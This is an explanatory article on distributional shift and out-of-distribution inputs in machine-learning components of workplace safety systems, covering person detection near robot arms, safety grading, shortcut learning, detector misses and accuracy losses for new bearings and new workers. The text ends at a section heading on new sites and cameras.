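# Distributional shift and out-of-distribution inputs in machine-learning components of workplace safety systems

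## What does machine learning do in workplace safety, and what is an out-of-distribution input?

Some workplace safety systems contain machine-learning models, which are programs that engineers fit to example data instead of writing the rules by hand. Such a model may detect people near a robot, hands near a saw blade or gas in the air. Distributional shift is a difference between the mix of situations in the example data and the mix that occurs when the model is in use. This is a safety problem because it can make the model's errors more frequent while every part of the equipment still works as its makers intended.

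*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory version of a production hall, located at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. It has a robot arm fixed in the middle and three cameras on the ceiling. Workers cross the hall, some carrying toolboxes, and automated guided vehicles (AGVs) deliver goods. The arm must stop when a person comes near, but it should keep working when an AGV does, since a collision between the two machines would hurt nobody. A light barrier would stop the arm for both. Telling them apart requires a description of what a person looks like from above. Nobody can write one that covers every posture and jacket, but a machine-learning model can learn a rough version from labelled pictures.

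The model can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report a person who is present. A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a person where there is only a vehicle or a shadow. Misses can injure people, and false alarms reduce production. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. A detector that reported a person in every frame would never miss anyone, but the arm would never move. An early laboratory test of camera-based person tracking for mobile robots, with a single participant, came fairly close to that, with 0% misses and 65% false-positive frames. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) attributes the pattern to the stop rule, which used a person's sideways position and discarded distance.

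### Present uses, sorted by what an error costs

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has collected 247 examples of AI in the industries it oversees, from its own staff and from an anonymous survey in late 2024. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, found AI used for maintenance, for safety paperwork such as risk assessments, for controlling vehicles and robots, and for monitoring workers by camera. The survey ran mainly on LinkedIn, so the collection is better evidence of which uses exist than of how common they are. A few years earlier, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning in machines, listed uses in quality control, process optimisation, condition monitoring and predictive maintenance, and left safety-related sensors outside its scope.

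The risk of injury depends less on the technology than on what happens when its output is wrong. Errors are most serious in a safety function, which is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. One example is stopping a robot arm when a person approaches. Equipment that people rely on to carry out a safety function is called a protective device and must meet a specified level of reliability. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces a certified camera sensor that stops a machine when a person appears in a critical zone.

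Other systems of this kind are still prototypes. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* divides the space around a robot into three zones, and the arm runs at full speed, slows down or stops depending on which zone a person is in. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot cell in a working factory, where a neural network estimates from three-dimensional sensor data how much of each zone an obstacle fills. If an obstacle fills more than 0.1% of the zone around the workspace, the robot stops. If it exceeds that threshold only in the surrounding strip, which begins at the table's edge, the robot slows to 70% of its normal speed. The monitor intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload material, but its developers call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

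An assistance system lowers risk but may not replace a required protective device. The best-known example is a camera system on a table saw that makes the blade drop when a hand comes close. IFA (2024), the research institute of the German Social Accident Insurance, approved the system on condition that the ordinary blade guard stays in place.

Many more systems only warn somebody. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes a vehicle camera that distinguishes people from other obstacles and alerts the driver. An article in the National Law Review mentions sensors that detect airborne hazards, and models that recognise vibration patterns in a conveyor motor that preceded earlier breakdowns. *Smart digital systems for improving safety and health*, from the European Union's workplace-safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists wearable protective equipment that detects gases, toxins, noise and dangerous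 heat, and the agency's case studies include a headband that monitors fatigue. Some of these devices need only a fixed threshold, while others depend on a learned model.

The last use is recording events for later review. In one of the HSE's examples, a model checks site camera footage for missing protective equipment and traffic violations and sends the clips to supervisors, who decide what to do. Failing to detect a violation leaves a gap in the statistics or an unsafe habit uncorrected, but it does not cause a machine to move toward anyone.

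The order is useful but has exceptions. A driver who trusts the warning may stop looking over their shoulder, and a missed warning can then lead to an injury almost as directly as a failed stop. Over-reliance was among the risks that Chambers and colleagues identified from their material.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Engineers grade a safety function by how rarely it fails dangerously. The machinery standard ISO 13849 has five grades, performance levels (PL) a to e, with e the most demanding. A second family of standards, based on the general standard IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems, grades by safety integrity level (SIL), and machinery uses SIL 1 to 3. Both scales use the average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour, or PFH. (Older texts call this a probability per hour; DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) notes that the change of name has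 no technical effect.) The ranges below come from ZVEI's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide by the German electrical industry's association. The third column converts them into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | about 1 to 11 years | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 38 years | none |
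| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | more than 1,140 years | 3 |

The long times are averages over many machines, not the expected lifespan of a single saw. In the SIL column, ZVEI pairs SIL 1 only with PL c, although SIL 1 allows any rate below 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which includes the PL b range.

The grade a machine needs depends on whether the injury would be reversible, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Under the guide's scheme, people cannot escape a part that moves faster than 1,000 mm per second and reaches them in under a second. For the arm in the Munich laboratory, Kurzidem and colleagues set a target of PL b, which means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

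To earn the grade, the designer must show a low failure rate, a suitable control architecture, enough self-diagnosis, protection against one cause disabling several channels at once, and measures against software faults. A miss does not always lead to a dangerous failure. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), which studies a system that predicts where a person's body will be in the next moments, expresses the relation as P(D) = P(F) · P(D | F), where F is a failed prediction, with part of the body outside the predicted region, and D is contact with the robot during a motion that the system had judged safe. To estimate P(D | F), the researchers replay failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on their assumption about how close real workers come to the robot.

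These grades were developed around parts that wear out. Relays, for example, fail at random, so a manufacturer can estimate their failure rate by testing a thousand of them and counting the failures. Software does not wear out, and ZVEI notes that its failures have systematic causes. A learned model is also software, so if it misses a crouching worker in one frame, it will probably miss the same worker in the same crouch in the next. Its number of failures per hour therefore depends on how often workers crouch as well as on the model itself.

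### Training, testing and the assumption behind the test

In this example, the input x is a camera image and the correct answer y is "person" or "no person". The distribution p(x, y) describes how often each image occurs together with each answer in the workplace. The training distribution is the p(x, y) from which the developers' examples came.

Training adjusts the model f so that its answers f(x) agree with the labels. A loss function L gives each answer a penalty, say 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. What the developers would like to make small is the true risk, the average penalty over everything the model will ever meet:

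R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the true p(x, y).

Nobody knows the true p(x, y), so they minimise the empirical risk, the average penalty over the n examples they have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A model can make the second number small by memorising its training examples, so developers keep part of the data out of training and count the errors on that part. If the held-out examples are numerous, and if they and all future data come independently from the same distribution, the error rate on the held-out examples is a good estimate of the error rate in use. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often take this "closed-world assumption" for granted.

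This assumption is easy to satisfy in a test. Suppose a team records the hall for two weeks in March and sets aside every tenth image for the test. Those images show the same lamps, the same camera angle and mostly the same people in the same overalls as the rest. An error rate of 1% on them is sound evidence about that hall in those two weeks, but the test does not show whether the rate will hold in December or after the plant hires a cleaning contractor with different uniforms.

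### Three kinds of distributional shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y).

Here p(x) is how often each image occurs, p(y) is how often each answer is correct, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given image. Each can change.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the plant might add a night shift and turn off half the lamps. The images get darker, but the correct answer for an image of a person is still "person". The model may get it wrong because it was trained on few dark images. Hodge and colleagues list other causes: a blurred lens, more fog than the designers foresaw, and a temperature in Fahrenheit sent to software written for Celsius.

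In a prior shift, which Hodge and colleagues call label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y), the look of each class, does not. For example, 2 in 100 training images might show a person, and the share might rise to 20 in 100 after the plant moves a walkway next to the robot. If people look the same as before, the model misses the same fraction of them. But because ten times as many images now show a person, it produces ten times as many misses, even though no single image looks unusual.

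In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. For example, if a company lowers its limit for solvent vapour, some sensor readings labelled "safe" in the training data now mean that people should leave the room. If the readings themselves stay the same, a check that looks only at inputs cannot detect the shift, so someone has to update the system when the limit changes.

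Real changes rarely involve only one of the three kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues mention a hospital robot that moves from working with staff to working with patients, which can change both what its sensors record and how it should respond. Shifts also differ in speed. The walkway moves overnight, while dust builds up on a lens over months. A gradual shift like this is called drift.

### New objects, and known objects that look different

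A distributional shift concerns the whole mix of data, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input of a kind that the training distribution contains rarely or never. However, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term OOD to an entire data set whose distribution differs from the training data, while work on detection mostly applies it to one image at a time.

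Distributional shift and unfamiliar inputs can each occur without the other. The new walkway changes the mix of images, but every image is still of a familiar kind. A worker may lie on the floor once a year to look under a conveyor, producing an unfamiliar image in a hall where nothing has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the same point about outliers, which can come from a sparse region of the training distribution without any shift.

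Inputs can be unfamiliar in two ways. A semantic OOD input shows a kind of object for which the model has no class, such as a four-legged inspection robot in a hall where the model has classes only for people and AGVs. Any class the model assigns to the robot is wrong, and if it classifies the robot as a person, the arm stops unnecessarily. A non-semantic OOD input shows an object that fits one of the model's classes but appears under new conditions or with a new appearance. Kurzidem and colleagues found three groups of safety-critical failures, all involving non-semantic inputs for which "person" was the correct class: people partly hidden by a box or another object, people in unusual poses (such as bending down to tie a shoe), and people in unexpected clothing (such as a fire-protection suit).

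For the arm, then, a familiar class in an unfamiliar form is more dangerous than a new class. Much of the research on OOD detection prioritises new classes instead. *COOkeD* (2025) states the convention that the detector's task is to find new classes, and that a known class with a changed appearance counts as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. This is reasonable for sorting photographs, but in a robot cell, a detector that meets this standard perfectly could treat the worker in the fire suit as normal input.

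### The operational design domain

Separately, engineers write a list of the conditions under which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). The idea comes from automated driving, where the list covers conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026). Factories have no standard list yet. Kurzidem and colleagues wrote their own, with entries for the environment (dust, light, temperature), the scenery of the hall and everything that moves. One entry covers people walking at up to 1,600 mm per second and moving their arms and legs at up to 2,000 mm per second.

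"Outside the ODD" and "out-of-distribution" mean different things. People write the ODD, whereas the training distribution is whatever the cameras recorded. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of vision-based aircraft landing, notes that in theory the two regions need not be related.

The worker tying a shoe is out-of-distribution because the usual training sets show people standing or walking upright. The scene is still inside the operational design domain (ODD), since the light is adequate, the worker is moving slowly, and none of the listed conditions rules out bending down.

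Suppose someone runs past the arm at 2,500 mm per second, and the training pictures include many runners. The image is familiar and the model detects the person at once, but the runner is outside the ODD. If the arm needs half a second to stop, a person at the permitted walking speed covers 0.8 m in that time and the runner covers 1.25 m. A protective distance designed for walkers may therefore be too short, even if the model makes no error.

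Both boundaries therefore need monitoring, with different instruments. A light meter can check an entry about illumination, but it can't show whether the model's training data included fire suits. Some entries, such as walking speed, are hard to check without a camera and a second learned model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that such a detector will make its own errors, and that new objects will appear in an open environment even when every listed condition holds.

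## Why does a model make more errors when the data change?

A test gives a model's error rate as an average over many situations, and the average moves when the same situations occur in different proportions. Let e(x) be the expected penalty on input x. With a loss of 0 or 1, this is the probability that the model gets x wrong. Over the training distribution, the expected error is

R_train(f) = Σ p_train(x) · e(x),

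and over the distribution in use it is

R_use(f) = Σ p_use(x) · e(x),

where each sum runs over all possible inputs. The value of e(x) depends on the model's answer f(x) and on how likely each answer is to be correct, p(y | x). The model stays fixed after training, and a covariate shift leaves p(y | x) as it was. So e(x) is the same in both sums, and only the weights differ.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in normal light and 20% in glare. If 5% of the images that show a person have glare, the overall miss rate is

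0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

In winter the sun is low and shines through the hall door for hours, and the share of glare rises to 40%:

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%.

The miss rate has more than quadrupled, although the model handles each kind of image as well as before. An engineer who knew the miss rates with and without glare, and the new share of images with glare, could have predicted the increase. But if the test set had contained no glare, the engineer would not have known the 20% miss rate for images with glare, and could not have recovered it by reweighting the test results.

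In *Distributional shift*, Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a greater shift means poorer performance. The calculations show that the direction of the shift matters too. If the plant hung blinds over the door, the images would also change a good deal, but the miss rate would fall toward 1%.

The model is much worse in glare partly because training minimises the average error, which the National Academies point out trades accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. Suppose an adjustment would cut the miss rate in glare from 20% to 10% but raise it in normal light from 1% to 2%. If 5% of the data have glare, the average miss rate rises from 1.95% to 2.4%, so training would not make the adjustment. If 40% have glare, the same adjustment cuts the average from 8.6% to 5.2%. The Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that is trained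 on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

### What an alarm is worth when hazards become rarer

A prior shift changes how often the hazard occurs but not how it looks, so the detector's sensitivity s (the share of hazards it reports) and its false-alarm rate a (the share of harmless inputs it reports) stay constant. The probability that an alarm is right does not, because it also depends on how often the hazard is present, π:

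P(hazard | alarm) = s · π / (s · π + a · (1 − π)).

A detector might have 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the hazard is present in 100 of 1,000 inputs, the detector reports 95 of the hazards on average and raises 45 false alarms, so 68% of its alarms are right. If the hazard is present in only 10 of the 1,000 inputs, it reports 9.5 of them on average and raises 49.5 false alarms, so 16% of its alarms are right.

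The overall error rate is 5% in both cases, so a plant that tracks only accuracy would see no change. For an automatic stop the difference is small, with 45 false stops in one case and 49.5 in the other. It could be large for a warning to a driver, who may stop looking up after finding that five warnings in six are false. A shift the other way, like the new walkway next to the robot, makes each alarm more likely to be true.

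### Shortcuts

Many of a model's weaknesses have little to do with poor visibility. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. A network relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

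A model trained on images from a production hall can learn to detect people by the background or their clothing. If nearly everyone in the training images wears an orange vest, a patch of orange on the walkway predicts a person almost as well as the outline of a body does, and it is probably easier to learn. The model may then miss a visitor in a grey coat. A test on held-out images from the same hall cannot reveal this problem, because nearly everyone in those images wears an orange vest too.

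In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks relied on certain cues more than others. The researchers argue that far more parameter settings implement a simple cue than a complicated one, so training is more likely to produce a network that uses a simple cue.

The harm from a shortcut has the same arithmetic as glare. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, studied 40 open vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They estimate the error in a new setting as

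error in use ≈ source error + reliance × shift,

where reliance is the extra error the model makes when a cue misleads, and shift is the share of cases in which it does. Put into this form, the glare example reads 1% + 19% × 0.05 = 1.95%.

One study measured a model's reliance on the scene by erasing an object from a photograph, leaving the things that usually accompany it, and asking the model whether the object was there. The measure was the model's error rate on this question minus its error rate when asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. One proposed use is checking for safety equipment in a building inspection. The dangerous error there is a false "yes", such as reporting a fire extinguisher on an empty bracket, and the rest of the scene makes that answer more likely.

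Ordinary test scores did not predict this weakness well. Across 18 of the models, rankings by error on randomly chosen objects and by false "yes" answers about objects that the scene suggested were nearly unrelated. When the researchers chose a model by their formula instead of by source error alone, error fell from 30.4% to 18.8% on new images from two collections, where most questions were misleading. The formula did not help on a third collection, contrary to their prediction, so it is better treated as an approximation.

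Removing a shortcut requires examples in which the cue and the label disagree, and these are scarce almost by definition. In most of the data sets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the rare groups had two validation samples each. Scores on those samples overestimated the corrected models' performance on test data and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. Estimating a model's accuracy on new data without labels is also hard. The methods that *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares for this task failed where a strong spurious correlation separated the groups.

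### Confidence far from the training data

A model's confidence is an unreliable warning that an input is unlike any in its training data. Most classifiers compute a score f_k for each class k and use the softmax function, e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r), to convert the scores into confidences that add up to 1. Training penalises wrong confidence only on the training examples, so on other inputs the confidence is whatever the fitted function happens to give.

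Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for one large family of networks, confidence is almost always high far from the training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

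When α grows, the scaled input αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Within that region, each class's score changes linearly with α. The lead of the class with the largest slope therefore grows without limit, and its softmax confidence approaches 1. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. At five times the distance, the lead is about 10 and the confidence is 99.995%.

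The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The network is piecewise linear. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU units qualify, as do max and average pooling. Smooth activation functions do not.
- Within a region, no two classes have identical slopes.
- The result holds for almost every starting input, with exceptions of total volume zero.
- Inputs can grow without limit.

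The theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. Their measurements are more relevant to a camera system. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers, for which it had no correct class, and 83% on random noise. The size of the problem varies between networks, and one trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 46% on noise.

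One remedy is to train the network to give low confidence on noise and on the worst-case variations of it. This lowered a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on house numbers from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other things, stayed at 76%. The CIFAR-100 result is more of a concern for a robot cell, because a worker in an unfamiliar suit looks more like the training data than a house number does.

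### Why a miss is silent

A classifier gives every image an answer and a confidence score, though the score may be misleading. An object detector, the usual type of model for finding people in a camera image, gives a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. If it misses the only person in the hall, the list is empty, just as it would be if nobody were there. Without a box there is no confidence score, so a rule such as "stop if confidence is low" is not triggered.

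In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced where a detector can lose an object. The detector starts with candidate regions, about 1,000 in the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN and 163,206 for a 640 × 480 image in the one-stage RetinaNet. It adjusts their edges, scores each for every class and for "background", discards those that score below a threshold, and deletes overlapping duplicates. It can miss a person because no candidate covers them, because the adjustment moves the box off them, or because every well-placed box scores as background. The step that deletes duplicates can also keep a badly placed box and remove the good one. If the detector instead puts the person in another class, a box still appears on the screen.

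A light barrier lets a machine run only while its receiver detects the beam, so the machine stops if the lamp fails, just as it does when a person blocks the beam.

Shortcuts can also cause misses of this kind. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) examines objects that the pretrained detector Grounding DINO missed and traces some of these failures to the objects' surroundings, in one case a corkboard. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual summary score for detectors, can hide individual misses because it averages over classes. *LFA* (2026), which trains a second network to recognise a detector's failures, therefore labels an image as an error if the detector misses even one object in it.

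### A bound that is too loose to use

Learning theory does offer an upper limit on the error in a new setting. The best-known version comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers two-class problems, with a source domain S where the labelled data come from and a target domain T where the model will work. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the set H of models that training could produce satisfies

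ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4 · √[(2d · log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the error on the factory floor, and ε_S(h) is the error on the source data.
- d̂(U_S, U_T) is a divergence estimated from unlabelled samples U_S and U_T. Take any two models in H and compare how often they disagree in each place. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces.
- The square root is an allowance for estimating that gap from only m′ inputs per place. The number d, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the models in H are.
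- λ is the error in S plus the error in T of the single model in H that does best on both together.

On a factory floor, three of the four terms on the right of the bound are a problem. Computing λ requires labelled data from the floor, and anyone with enough of those data could measure ε_T directly. The divergence is a worst case over pairs of models, so it reaches its maximum of 2 if any pair always disagrees on December images and never on March ones. The bound adds half the divergence, which is then enough to allow an error of 100%. A flexible network can probably separate two seasons that well by the light alone.

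The sampling term is also too large to be useful. With a VC dimension of one million and a million images from each place, it is about 21, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take roughly ten trillion images from each place. The images would also have to be independent, which successive video frames are not, and show the floor as it will be, including next month's changes.

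Ben-David and colleagues describe the bound as relative to the best joint model, not as an absolute guarantee. It is still useful as a list of what can go wrong: the model was already poor, the inputs changed, the sample was small, or no single model works well in both settings.

### Do larger pretrained models solve the problem?

A model trained on a large part of the web's images might encounter little in a factory that differs from its training data. Older evidence also links higher accuracy on familiar data to higher accuracy on shifted data, with exceptions that matter for safety. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on familiar data often predicted accuracy on shifted data almost perfectly, along a straight line once the axes were rescaled. Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data. In one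 exception, models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a hospital outside the training data.

Newer models handle unfamiliar images better. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that blur and noise, the standard robustness tests of a few years ago, are common in web images and so are familiar to models trained on those images. They invented six artificial distortions and compared models with 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions.

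Yet the accuracy of one large pretrained model in the same study fell from 99.8% on clean images to between 24.6% and 88.2% on distorted ones, depending on the distortion. It was lowest when stickers covered parts of the object. Further training on the exact distortions raised accuracy on the sticker images from 24.6% to 67.4%, so those images contained useful information that the original model was not using.

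Models can also make more errors on common objects when these are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked ten vision-language models about such objects in *OODBench*. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.95% on ordinary cases to 65.13% on the hardest group. Its recall, the share of questions with the correct answer "yes" that it answered "yes", fell from 95.68% to 71.00%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hardest group by about ten points but lowered GPT-4o's. These figures probably overstate the problem today, because GPT-4o is several generations old and Lin and colleagues picked the test cases with the help of two older pretrained models that scored them poorly. The shortcut measurements by Mohammad and Younis are more recent and also come from pretrained models.

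How much pretraining helps depends on what the detector has to find. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretrained detectors do very well on common objects such as cars and pedestrians. On 100 data sets chosen for unusual concepts, many of them industrial or medical, Grounding DINO had a mean average precision of 16, compared with 49.2 on an earlier collection from the same website. Specialised detectors such as Grounding DINO still outperformed general models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was trained on far more data. This suggests that, in a workplace, pretraining helps a detector find people but may help less with a missing blade guard or a hand half hidden by a plank.

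The choice of pretrained model also matters, and a newer one is not necessarily safe. *NFAD* (2026) tests anomaly detection under changed recording conditions, where a score of 50 is chance. Before any correction, one supervised model scored 55.2, the widely used DINOv2 scored 63.0, and its successor DINOv3 scored 86.7. In *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), features from the middle of pretrained vision transformers held up better than those from the final layer when the data differed from the pretraining data. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* that larger models make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

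So pretraining lowers e(x) for many inputs, but not to the same level for all of them, so a plant still has to measure it on its own images. Additional training on those images usually helps. In the Roboflow experiments, Grounding DINO did best of all the models after training on about ten examples per class. However, training against shortcuts can increase other errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), two vision-language models trained on a growing variety of misleading cues became better at resisting new cues but worse at ordinary pictures.

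## Which changes happen at work, and how much accuracy do they cost?

Measuring the accuracy lost to a change requires testing the same trained model twice, on held-out data from the old setting and on data from the new one. The first score is often too high because developers commonly shuffle all their recordings and set some aside at random for the test. Neighbouring frames of one video, or readings from one worker, can then end up in both the training and test sets, so the model can score well by recognising the worker or the camera. A grouped split avoids this problem, called data leakage, by keeping all data from one worker, machine or site in the same set.

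### New loads and new machine parts

Fault diagnosis offers the cleanest measurements. A bearing holds a rotating shaft in place, and damage to its rings or balls changes how the machine vibrates. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, trained a neural network to detect such damage, then varied the test data without retraining it. In earlier comparisons, researchers retrained the model for each way of splitting the data into training and test sets, so a lower score could have come from training on fewer bearings.

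The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for raw vibration signals from three university laboratories. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen signal with a given fault above one without it, and guessing gives 50%.

| Test signals | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later part of the training recordings | 99.9% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Same bearings and operating condition, new recordings | – | 98.6% | – |
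| Same bearings, different operating condition | – | 86.9% | 100% |
| New bearings | 87.3% | 54.3% | 63.2% |

On the Paderborn data, changing the load and speed lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while changing the bearings lowered it by 44 and left the network barely better than chance. The 44-point drop is an average across 20 ways of dividing the bearings, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The Case Western figure comes from an extreme test in which each network learned from a single signal per fault type.

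With more training data and tuned settings, the best models scored 93.1%, 79.6% and 85.1% on new bearings from the three laboratories. Models with these scores can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, the best Paderborn model also flagged 60% of the signals that had no such fault. The corresponding figure for inner-ring faults was 24%.

Vieira and colleagues used simulated bearings to explain how a test can be so misleading. Three features carry information about the fault. Each averages 0 for a healthy bearing and 1.5 for a faulty one, with random noise of variance 1. Averaging the three reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√3, and the best cut-off is halfway between the two means, at 0.75. The highest accuracy that anyone can reach from these features is therefore

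Φ(0.75 · √3) ≈ Φ(1.30) ≈ 90.3%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each simulated bearing also has an identity feature of its own, which has nothing to do with faults. When the test used bearings from the training set, simple models scored above 90.3%, which they could do only by using identity. The leaky test also favoured the wrong model. Logistic regression beat a small decision tree on known bearings, but the tree did better on new ones once the training set contained at least four bearings.

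Testing models on bearings that also appear in the training data is still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing diagnosis. Eight split their data at random, nine split by operating condition (usually load), and one did not describe its split. None kept each bearing entirely in either the training or the test set, and 17 of the 18 reported scores above 97%. There is some evidence that high accuracy is possible without this overlap. The study that first published the Paderborn data reported 98.3% accuracy with what appears to be a strict split by bearing, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

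All these tests used one test bench. Moving to a different machine would probably reduce accuracy more, because the housing and the sensor mounting change along with the bearing. Accuracy also depends on the kind of damage. In earlier work on the Paderborn bearings, models trained on artificial damage did poorly on bearings that had worn out naturally. This is a problem because plant staff can easily drill a hole in a spare bearing but may wait years for enough natural failures to train a model.

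Vieira and colleagues increased the number of different bearings while holding the amount of training constant, and scores on new bearings rose in all three collections. Adding more recordings of the same bearings did not solve the problem.

### New workers

With wearable sensors, the change is in the person wearing them. *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* (Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 13 people performing 16 construction activities in a laboratory, with motion sensors at the hip, on the upper back and at the shoulder or hand. A system that recognises these activities could warn workers about lifting and postures that strain muscles and joints.

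Ul Haq and colleagues trained on recordings of twelve people, tested on the thirteenth, and repeated this until everyone had been left out once. Accuracy averaged 77.5% and ranged from 61.9% to 88.7% depending on the person left out. Other studies of the same recordings report accuracies of up to 99.9%.

A random split would be especially misleading here because the model receives movement data in five-second windows that start one second apart, so neighbouring windows share four seconds. If a developer randomly assigns 20% of the windows to the test set, the chance that both neighbours of a test window are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The other 96% of test windows have at least one near-copy in the training data.

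New workers alone don't explain the drop from 99.9% to 77.5%, since the studies also used different models. An earlier study that Ul Haq and colleagues cite allows a fairer comparison. Its network scored 98.7% in a five-part test and 91.2% when the researchers left out one participant at a time. But a neural network that Ul Haq and colleagues trained from scratch reached only 55.7% on new people, so a more complex model doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

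Including some of a new worker's own data in training improved accuracy. For the four people with the lowest scores, adding 30% of each person's recordings to the training set raised average accuracy from 68.4% to 85.2%. Those recordings came from the same laboratory tasks as the test data, so the gain might be smaller on a building site. An employer would also have to collect and label such recordings for every new worker.

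Average accuracy does not always fall for new people. *Electrodermal Activity as a Unimodal Signal for Aerobic Exercise Detection* (2026) reports results for detecting exercise from the skin's electrical conductance. The best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 0.91 both under a random split and for people left out of training, but the standard deviation was 0.11 under the random split and 0.22 for the people left out. Some increase is expected when each test covers one person instead of a mixture, and the two scores came from different models. Still, a supervisor who relied on the average would not know that the device worked much less well for some of the crew.

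Neither experiment measured fatigue or heat strain, but both deal with the same obstacle, that people's bodies differ. For driver fatigue, *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) sets out separate tests for known and unknown people, using brain-wave recordings from one group of 23 and another of 11. The test on known people is relevant if a company calibrates the device for each driver, but only the test on unknown people applies if drivers share devices without individual calibration. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) notes that a random split can give much higher scores than a test on unknown people, so it is not a substitute.

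### New sites and cameras

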